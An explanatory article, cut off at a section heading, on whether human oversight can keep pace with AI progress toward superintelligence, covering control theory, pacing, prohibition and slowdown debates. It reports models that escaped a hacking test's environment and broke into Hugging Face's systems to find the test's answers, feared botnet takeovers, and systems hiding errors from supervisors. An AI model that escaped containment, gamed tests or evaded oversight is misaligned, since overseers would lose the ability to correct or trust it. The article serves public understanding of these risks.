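# Whether human control can keep pace with AI progress toward superhuman systems

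## What it means for human control to keep pace with AI

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to notice what AI systems and their developers are doing, to understand it, and to change it while they still can. AI systems are improving quickly, partly because AI now helps to build them, and many people doubt that human understanding and decision-making can keep up. The doubt is greatest about *superhuman AI*, or superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats everyone at chess, or proves theorems that no mathematician could prove, is not superhuman in this sense if people do better at most other things.

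Human control can keep pace with AI without people thinking as fast as a machine, as long as they can intervene in time to prevent harm. A driver can't follow an engine that turns over thousands of times a minute, but she can still control the car if she is able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) makes the same comparison. A car keeps moving while its driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if she has no time to react.

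### The steps of control

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a research-group leader who hands her correspondence to an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal by acting instead of only answering questions. The agent drafts replies, declines requests and schedules meetings, dozens of items an hour. Suppose that it starts telling journalists about unpublished results. Regaining control takes five steps:

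1. She *notices* the replies. For this she needs access to the outgoing mail and time to read it.
2. She *understands* what went wrong. Perhaps one journalist tricked the agent, or perhaps it misread an instruction and every reply is suspect.
3. She *decides* what to do, which takes the authority to overrule the agent. She has it; a junior employee watching over a company's system may not.
4. She *acts*. There has to be a permission she can revoke or an instruction she can rewrite.
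5. She *checks the result*, because the new instruction may have fixed nothing.

Every step takes time, and a failure at any one of them undoes the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar list of what human reviewers need: usable evidence, time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality, whatever the reviewer's job title. The same steps apply when a company reviews a new model or a parliament reviews an industry, though what counts as control differs between the two.

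Engineers have studied this kind of work for decades under the name of supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan's theory, which Baum and colleagues build on, gives the supervisor of an automated process five functions: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. AI agents make it even harder, because a group leader who approves every message loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she only reads a weekly summary, she learns too late that journalists have the results. Baum and colleagues therefore want much of the supervision to happen before the agent acts, through rules, limits and conditions under which it must stop and ask, and afterwards, through inspection of its logs. This reduces the burden of monitoring but requires more understanding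 beforehand, since the rules are only as good as their author's grasp of what the agent might do.

### Three speeds

The complaint that AI moves too fast can refer to three different things, and they strain different steps.

*Operating speed* is how fast an AI system thinks and acts. Greater speed makes it harder for people to notice a problem and act on it, since the harm may be complete before anyone looks. But people already use machines that act faster than they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it. This is tolerable because engineers and inspectors can understand and check the system beforehand, and it will not have changed by the time the emergency comes.

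*Development speed*, the rate at which new and better systems arrive, makes AI systems harder to understand and check, because what people learned about one model may not hold for the next. Understanding even one model is slow. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI models as grown more than designed. Researchers can study individual mechanisms inside a model without being able to explain the whole, and they find it increasingly hard to determine how capable a model is.

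*Diffusion speed* is how fast the effects spread through society. It mostly strains deciding and acting, because the legislators, judges and regulators who have to respond follow procedures that take months or years. Diffusion can lag far behind development. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarks that daily life mostly went on as before when chatbots passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Even slow diffusion can be hard to follow. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a warehouse where robots take over internal transport while people go on picking and packing. Employment statistics show that the workers still have their jobs, but not that the work has changed.

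AI Impacts adds the speed at which AI might produce other new technologies, such as weapons. It also lists the objection, which applies to every kind of speed, that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them as well as the risks themselves. Whether these effects cancel out is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one step of control to the next.

### Recursive self-improvement

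*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. It is "full" when the process needs no human. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It matters for control because AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it, as Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI and its rival Anthropic intend to eventually reduce the human role to reading the results of experiments run by AI systems and reviewing those systems' reports, according to Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*. People would then depend on AI even to notice problems.

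Companies use the term "self-improvement" loosely. Some mean any contribution of AI to the next model, while others mean only a loop that runs by itself. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that self-improvement in the loose sense has gone on for years, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. By September 2026, the model Claude led about a quarter of the model research at Anthropic, its developer, under human supervision. That same month, OpenAI wrote that self-improvement in the strict sense was not happening, as Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that self-improvement has begun unless they know which kind is meant.

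Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims that the term combines: that AI assists research, that the gains feed back into better assistance, and that the process can sustain itself with little human direction. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, let alone the third. An experiment that a model writes in minutes may still wait weeks for computing power. Checking the results, the last step of control, also slows progress, and it seems to limit machines as well as people. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* describes a July 2026 analysis of 1,250 papers on self-improvement, by researchers at UC Riverside and the Illinois Institute of Technology. They found limited self-improvement, confined to areas such as coding and mathematics where a machine can verify the answer. They warned that a model that grades its own work can reinforce its confident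 mistakes.

### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Scholars call this the *pacing problem*, and Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) credits the legal scholar Gary Marchant with stating it in 2011. A related problem is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, but by the time they are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily.

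Lawmakers can err by acting too early as well as too late. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the US Congress passed in 1986 to target people who broke into sensitive computer systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. As computers became common in workplaces, the wording could plausibly have made it a crime to check personal email at work. The Supreme Court narrowed the reading in 2021. In terms of the five steps, the correction came 25 years after Congress acted to extend the law.

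The delays in the pacing problem are at least things one can time. Liu, who writes about robots, proposes three clocks:

- how long it takes until the effects of a deployment become reliably visible;
- how long institutions then take to begin a substantive response;
- how long it takes for help to reach the people affected.

A government's response is counted here as complete only when a new enforceable obligation takes effect, so a minister's statement or a preliminary consultation is not enough. By this measure, the European Union's response through its AI Act is still incomplete. The Act applies generally from August 2026, but its main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. These intervals are long by the standards of AI development, but they don't by themselves show that anything is out of control.

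### The capability-control gap

The *capability-control gap* is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can evaluate, constrain and interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to govern them. If capability grows faster than control, $G$ rises.

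The formula is less precise than it looks because capability and control have no common unit. Nobody knows how to subtract quality of oversight from skill at programming, for example. Scoring each from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the choice of scales would then determine how large the gap is and how fast it seems to grow. The subtraction makes sense only when capability is measured by what it requires of a particular safeguard.

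The group leader's agent is such a case. Suppose an assistant can properly read 200 of its messages a day. If the agent goes from sending 50 messages a day to sending 120, the gap $G$ widens from $50 - 200 = -150$ messages a day to $-80$, but the assistant still reads everything. If the agent instead sends 300 messages every day, $G$ stays at 100, and 100 messages go out unread each day. Judging whether control is adequate therefore requires knowing the level of the gap as well as its trend, and setting a threshold for how much is too much (zero, in this example).

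Even this number covers only reading, not whether the assistant would recognize a leak. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer to assess each kind of failure separately, because improvements elsewhere can hide a missing safeguard in a total. They treat delay the same way. When consequential changes arrive faster than people can assess them and respond, safeguards may still hold, either because existing restrictions already cover the change or because the developer postpones deployment until new ones are ready. Much of the dispute over slowing AI down is about whether developers will wait.

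### Meaningful human control

A person can be present and have a button to press without controlling anything that matters. What such a person lacks is called *meaningful human control*. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, Article 36, an organization that campaigns against autonomous weapons, introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. It still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed philosophical account, which sets two necessary conditions for such control.

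*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies did not meet this requirement, because it had learned to detect snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs contained. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so its good results were not evidence of tracking.

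*Tracing* requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can both understand what it can do and see that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use someone else's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but the condition fails because no one person has both kinds of understanding. An organization cannot fix this by naming someone afterwards. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and argues that simply designating the safety driver as responsible would not have met the condition. The responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on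 it.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is culpable for that reason. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons sometimes don't identify one best action, so it is unclear what a system that tracks them should do.

Rapid development can undermine tracing in particular. A person who understood last year's system may not understand its replacement, so an organization can lose meaningful control of its AI just by upgrading, even if nothing malfunctions. Superhuman AI would make tracking harder too, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to be verifiable, which requires someone capable of verifying it.

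### Three answers

Some people think human control must fail as AI becomes superhuman, because people cannot supervise reasoning they cannot follow. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each expressed a version of this fear by 1965.

Others think control can hold if development slows. Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

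A third camp expects existing institutions to keep up without a slowdown. Dickinson argues that general law on fraud, contracts and injury already covers most of what new technologies do, and that rushed special rules tend to entrench large companies. One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) called the claim that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true". Courts can address the AI harms Dickinson discusses, such as defamation by chatbots and deepfakes, after they happen, but the other two camps worry about harms that would leave nobody able to sue.

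Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how fast AI is improving, how much of that speed comes from AI itself, and whether anyone outside the companies can document it. People also disagree about whether checking can grow as fast as the work that needs checking, and whether anyone could slow development in time if they decided they had to. There is also the question of what it would mean for people to control the outcome when AI is one of many technologies shaping it.

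## The view that control must fail as AI becomes superhuman

People who hold this view can accept that developers control today's AI reasonably well. They claim that control will fail at some point as AI becomes superhuman, and that no amount of diligence will restore it. People have made versions of this claim since around the time of the first electronic computers.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

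In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He expected them to surpass human abilities before long. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a remedy, but thought humanity would feel humbled even if it worked. He gave almost no argument for why machines would take control once they were more intelligent than people.

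Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made an argument based on speed in the journal *Science* in 1960. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts too late. He concluded that if people start a machine that is too fast to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His argument applies to any machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable, even if it isn't smarter than people.

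I. J. Good added recursive self-improvement to the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later dispute is about whether people can count on the machine being that docile.

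### The argument from speed

AI Impacts lays out a modern relative of Wiener's argument in four premises:

1. Advances in AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
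4. If people play no continuing part in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument is worded with "may" and "could", so it establishes only that AI could take the future out of human hands. Anyone who thinks control *must* fail has to replace "could" with "will", and that takes evidence about how fast things will move.

Some of that evidence concerns the physical world. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow laboratories and slow software may hold them back. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) turns this caveat into an objection. It argues that greater intelligence speeds up research only where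 testing an idea is hard, since otherwise one could just try everything. But where testing is hard, every test takes some time that no amount of intelligence can remove, as in a drug trial that follows patients for two years. An explosion of progress would therefore be slow, with major breakthroughs arriving over months or years.

This is a good objection to scenarios in which the world changes overnight. It is less reassuring about control, because a few months is very little time for a parliament to act. It is also weakest in mathematics and in software, which includes AI itself, because a test there may take seconds.

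The premise that speed reduces control holds when events surprise people, but they can do much of their thinking in advance, as engineers do for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. To prepare, however, people need some idea of what to prepare for. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as saying that if very little time passes between the first serious warning signs and highly capable AI, the warnings can't do much to change research or policy.

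People's part in events may not become negligible, because a fast mind with no access to anything can't do much. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* therefore treats access to critical infrastructure, rather than intelligence, as the main danger. Even a system that could talk people into almost anything would still have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints, such as separation of duties, independent identity checks and limits on how much authority anyone can delegate. If a power company requires two people in different offices to approve a change, a manipulator has to fool both, and the change waits until they have answered. The paper concedes that such measures fail if a system bypasses them before anyone can respond and acts as soon as it gains access. Wiener's fast, irrevocable machine would be such a system. The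 chokepoints also help only as long as people keep them in place.

The last premise concerns what happens after people have lost control. AI Impacts lists the objection that deliberate steering may matter little to a civilization's survival. For instance, nobody planned the Industrial Revolution. But people made the countless small choices in it, and employers and governments needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. We have no historical example of a society whose members took no part in running it, so we have little evidence of how one would turn out. Perhaps people would lose control and not regret it, because the AI systems in charge happened to share their goals.

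### Control Inversion

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that superintelligence would absorb its makers' power instead of adding to it. It defines meaningful human control as people's ability to comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. In his view, constraining a superintelligence means competing with something faster, more strategic and more capable, and people lose such contests whatever advantages they start with. This argument assumes that the system's goals differ from its supervisors'. His second argument is stronger because it drops that assumption. He argues that even a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control over it would be impossible or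 meaningless.

He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If a decision is due within one working week, she has 48 minutes of her own time to hear about it, think and reply. Her staff are loyal, but they can't get their work done if they have to wait for her, so they stop asking about small things. Then they start to send her proposals with only one sensible option, and eventually they write a policy for acting when she is unavailable, which covers nearly all of the time. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff bypass the executive with good intentions, and finds the analogy quite persuasive. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race that Aguirre calls self-defeating.

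Depth may matter more than speed, though speed is the easiest of the three differences to picture. If the company stopped for a year so that its executive could read one report, the extra time would make up for her slowness but not for her lack of the concepts the staff used to write it. The staff could simplify the report, but then she would be approving the simplified version and would have to trust that they had left out nothing important.

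Aguirre's third argument is that competition pushes people to delegate anyway. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts with driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare. If AI makes better decisions, people will hand it most decisions where competence matters. A bank that requires human approval for each loan will lose customers to one that answers in a second. Each handover is voluntary and may well be sensible by itself. Researchers call the slow, cumulative version of this process gradual disempowerment.

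Aguirre allows that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, meaning systems with mathematically proven properties, whose developers expand their capability gradually and with extreme care. This would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His claim that control will fail is therefore about the current path of development, and could become false if developers changed course. Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. But full control is a demanding standard. Nobody fully controls a large company or an army, and partial control has often been good enough.

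### Ashby's law

Several defenders of this view appeal to control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state. One result they use is the *law of requisite variety*, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses.

The argument behind it is short. Take the research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence, and suppose that the agent can go wrong in 64 ways while she has 8 remedies. At least one remedy then has to serve for 8 or more of the faults. Suppose also that any given remedy leads to a different result for each fault. Then she must put up with at least $64/8 = 8$ different results, when she wanted only one. In general, if $D$ is the number of disturbances, $R$ the number of responses and $O$ the number of outcomes that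 the regulator can't avoid,

$$\log_2 O \ge \log_2 D - \log_2 R.$$

Here that leaves $6 - 3 = 3$ bits of variety that she can't remove. A superhuman system can do far more things than its supervisors have responses for, so it seems they can't hold it to the outcomes they want.

This doesn't follow, because the law assumes that one remedy never leads to the same result for two faults. The group leader can switch the agent off, and then all 64 faults have the same result: the agent sends nothing. The law counts only the variety that still matters to the supervisor's goal after she responds, and a crude response can remove a lot of variety at once. So the law doesn't require her to be as complex as the agent. But switching the agent off helps only if the switch works and she can do without the agent. The more her laboratory depends on the agent, the worse it is to switch it off.

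In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) interpret requisite variety broadly to include how often a supervisor can intervene and how fast she can react. They also use Roger Conant and Ashby's *good regulator theorem*, according to which whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to influence. This is closer to Aguirre's worry about depth, because a supervisor may have many ways to intervene without knowing what effect they will have.

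### The data-rate theorem

A second result connects control with speed. Control engineers proved the *data-rate theorem* around the turn of the century, for systems in which errors grow by a constant factor when nobody corrects them. A system may have several independent ways of drifting off course, called modes. If $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which an error in mode $i$ grows at each step, the mode is unstable when $|\lambda_i| > 1$. To keep the system in bounds, the controller has to receive more than

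$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits of information per step.

If there is one unstable mode, in which errors grow fourfold per step, the formula requires more than $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per step. Suppose the supervisor knows the error only to within an interval one centimetre wide. After a step, the interval is four centimetres wide. Two bits tell her which quarter of it contains the error, which brings the interval back to one centimetre, so she needs more than two bits to reduce her uncertainty.

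If the steps come once a second and the supervisor takes in 5 bits a second, she has more capacity than she needs. If the steps come ten times as often and each still multiplies the error by four, she needs more than 20 bits a second. She still has only 5, or half a bit per step, which leaves her 1.5 bits short at every step. Her uncertainty then grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, about 2.8, with each step, and after one second, or ten steps, it is $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times what it was. A supervisor with a fixed capacity here copes up to a certain speed and then fails very quickly rather than gradually.

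Errors overwhelm her when they grow too much per second, and a faster system need not make them grow faster. If the system takes ten times as many steps but each does a tenth as much, so that errors still grow fourfold per second, 5 bits a second are still enough. If errors shrink by themselves, the sum is empty, and by the theorem she needs no information. Nobody has measured anything like $\lambda$ for an AI company or for a society full of AI agents. Some errors there clearly compound, such as a flaw that one model passes on to its successors, while others die out, for example when a customer complains.

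The analogy also assumes that the supervisor has to make every correction herself. The F-16 fighter is aerodynamically unstable by design, and no pilot could correct it fast enough. Flight computers make the corrections many times a second, while the pilot decides where to fly. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. A delivery company, for example, sets rules and incentives for its drivers instead of steering their trucks. But one of their conditions is that the aims of whoever does the work fit well enough with the company's. Flight computers meet this condition because engineers can specify and test what they do. If AI systems supervise other AI systems, people need some reason to trust the supervisors.

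The theorem understates the supervisor's difficulty because it treats errors as drift and leaves out the possibility that a system hides them. Such a system would give her less useful information just when she needs more.

Neither result proves that people can't control superhuman AI. The results show that to prove it, someone would have to establish both that errors grow faster than people can correct them and that people can't safely hand the correction to anything else.

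### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that people already own software that far outperforms them at its task, and it hasn't disempowered them. A route planner, for example, makes thousands of small decisions on every trip and still takes its user where she wants to go. AI Impacts lists this objection as the main counterargument to its argument from inferiority.

Defenders can reply that route planners are narrow. The driver chooses the destination and can see whether she has arrived. Superhuman AI is by definition better at nearly all intellectual work, which includes advising people on what goals to pursue and persuading them that they have achieved those goals. AI Impacts also assumes that AI systems could often manipulate a situation to take decisions nobody meant to give them, which route planners can't do. I. J. Good's machine would differ from a route planner in both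 respects. Still, the objection shows that superior competence isn't enough for people to lose control. The argument also needs a claim about what the systems aim at or how much people hand over to them.

Another objection is to the comparison with a slow executive. If her company really wanted her in charge, it could wait for her and explain things in terms she understood. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that wants what its users want, could do the same for them.

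There are three replies, and they aren't equally good. One is that a company that waits for its executive on everything can move only as fast as she does, so competitors will overtake it. That is a reason to expect people not to insist on waiting, but it isn't an obstacle to control if they do insist, or if the competitors have to wait too.

A better reply is that if the company waits to ask its executive about only the most important matters, the company decides which matters those are. People could write criteria in advance, which works for dangers they can foresee. For other dangers, they depend on the system's judgment of what they would want to know.

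The third reply is that people would have no way to tell whether the system was aligned. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult he can trust, and must hire someone to run it. Interviews, trials and references won't help him much, because a dishonest candidate can do as well in them as an honest one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit to make a related point. On his account, people control those with power over them by contesting their decisions, which requires them to recognize when an interference is arbitrary. A child who can't tell fair decisions from unfair ones can't make use of a right to appeal them.

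Cotra's comparison is strong but not decisive. The child meets adults who are already formed and whose pasts are hidden, whereas developers train their systems, can copy them, and can repeat the same test many times. The replies do show that an AI that slows down when asked gives people control only for as long as it keeps choosing to comply, and the same is true of Good's docile machine.

Some researchers who take these arguments seriously don't conclude that control must fail. According to Reed's account of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that the plans would still work as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He also thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Someone can support a ban for these reasons alone,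 without believing that control is impossible.

### The case for prohibition

If people can't control a superintelligence once it exists, they have to control its developers now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, is the best-known advocate of this conclusion. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers reward behaviour, and that many different inner drives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Luck would therefore largely determine what a system pursued once it had more options, and very few of the things it might pursue would be best served by keeping people alive. They also argue that engineers couldn't learn from the first serious failure, as they usually do, because it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty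 that requires monitoring of large concentrations of AI chips and bans further steps toward superintelligence.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, set out a similar plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. To that end, it would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, and systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in.

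In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith illustrates the intuition behind such caution by saying that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans. He calls the comparison imperfect because people will control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents, and because intelligence may not best explain human power over other species.

Supporters disagree about how long a ban should last. A public statement from late 2025 calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The statement gathered more than 120,000 signatures in just over a month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). A conditional ban like this makes sense if researchers could still solve the problem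 of control, but a permanent ban makes more sense if the problem has no solution.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that violate it could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

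The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The early summary covered any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably fit this definition. By September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system had to exceed human performance across *most* domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The newer wording is narrower but still hard to apply, because a developer may not discover that a model meets the definition until after training it, when the developer has already broken the law. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which may be easier to enforce against because inspectors can look for it while it is happening.

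Under the bill, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. This provision fits badly with the view that motivates the bill. If Aguirre is right, people will have lost the ability to shut down a superintelligence by the time one exists, so the ban can work only by preventing one from being built.

The bill's supporters include current employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. In September 2026, the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its sponsors presented it, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

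## The view that control can hold if development is slowed

Many people who run AI companies agree that AI could progress beyond human control, but they think the outcome depends on how fast developers advance it. They want *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, to improve no faster than the safety work they require.

### What the extra time is for

Safety work takes calendar time. Researchers have to study how a new model behaves, engineers have to secure the computers it runs on, and legislators have to debate what to allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Researchers would have to use that time to advance alignment.

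Suppose researchers need three more years of safety work at their present rate, but AI will reach a dangerous level in 18 months. If developers work half as fast, AI takes three years to reach that level, and the researchers finish just in time. But this assumes that safety research continues at its present rate. If researchers can learn only from new models, halving the rate at which new models arrive also halves the rate of safety progress, and after three years the researchers are no better prepared than they would have been after 18 months.

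Amodei concedes that safety research depends on capability to some extent. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. On this view, a slowdown is most useful when models resemble dangerous future models but are not yet very dangerous themselves, and that period may be short.

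According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki expects AI to help with safety work too, but doubts it will speed up that work as much as it could speed up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. If AI does speed up both equally, the case for slowing down is much weaker.

### Who wants to slow down, and how much

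In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

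The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks for the ability to slow AI development but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown was a good idea. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders worry about acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a particular slowdown.

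A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models taking a test of hacking skills had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers.

In September, Amodei gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other was that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to admit outside evaluators, and those in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also asked democratic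 governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes five principles for legislation but still opposes a pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, wants the benefits of AI, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Senator Sanders replied more bluntly that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei thinks that developers can avoid the danger if they go slowly enough to stay in control.

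OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its proposal, unlike his, doesn't depend on alignment being the only problem. OpenAI wants to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding. Aguirre's argument about the well-meaning superintelligence is close to this, but he takes it as a reason to leave the current path. OpenAI would keep building up to a limit and raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence,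 says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

OpenAI also unilaterally paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. The company complains that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without it knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

### Christiano's coin flip

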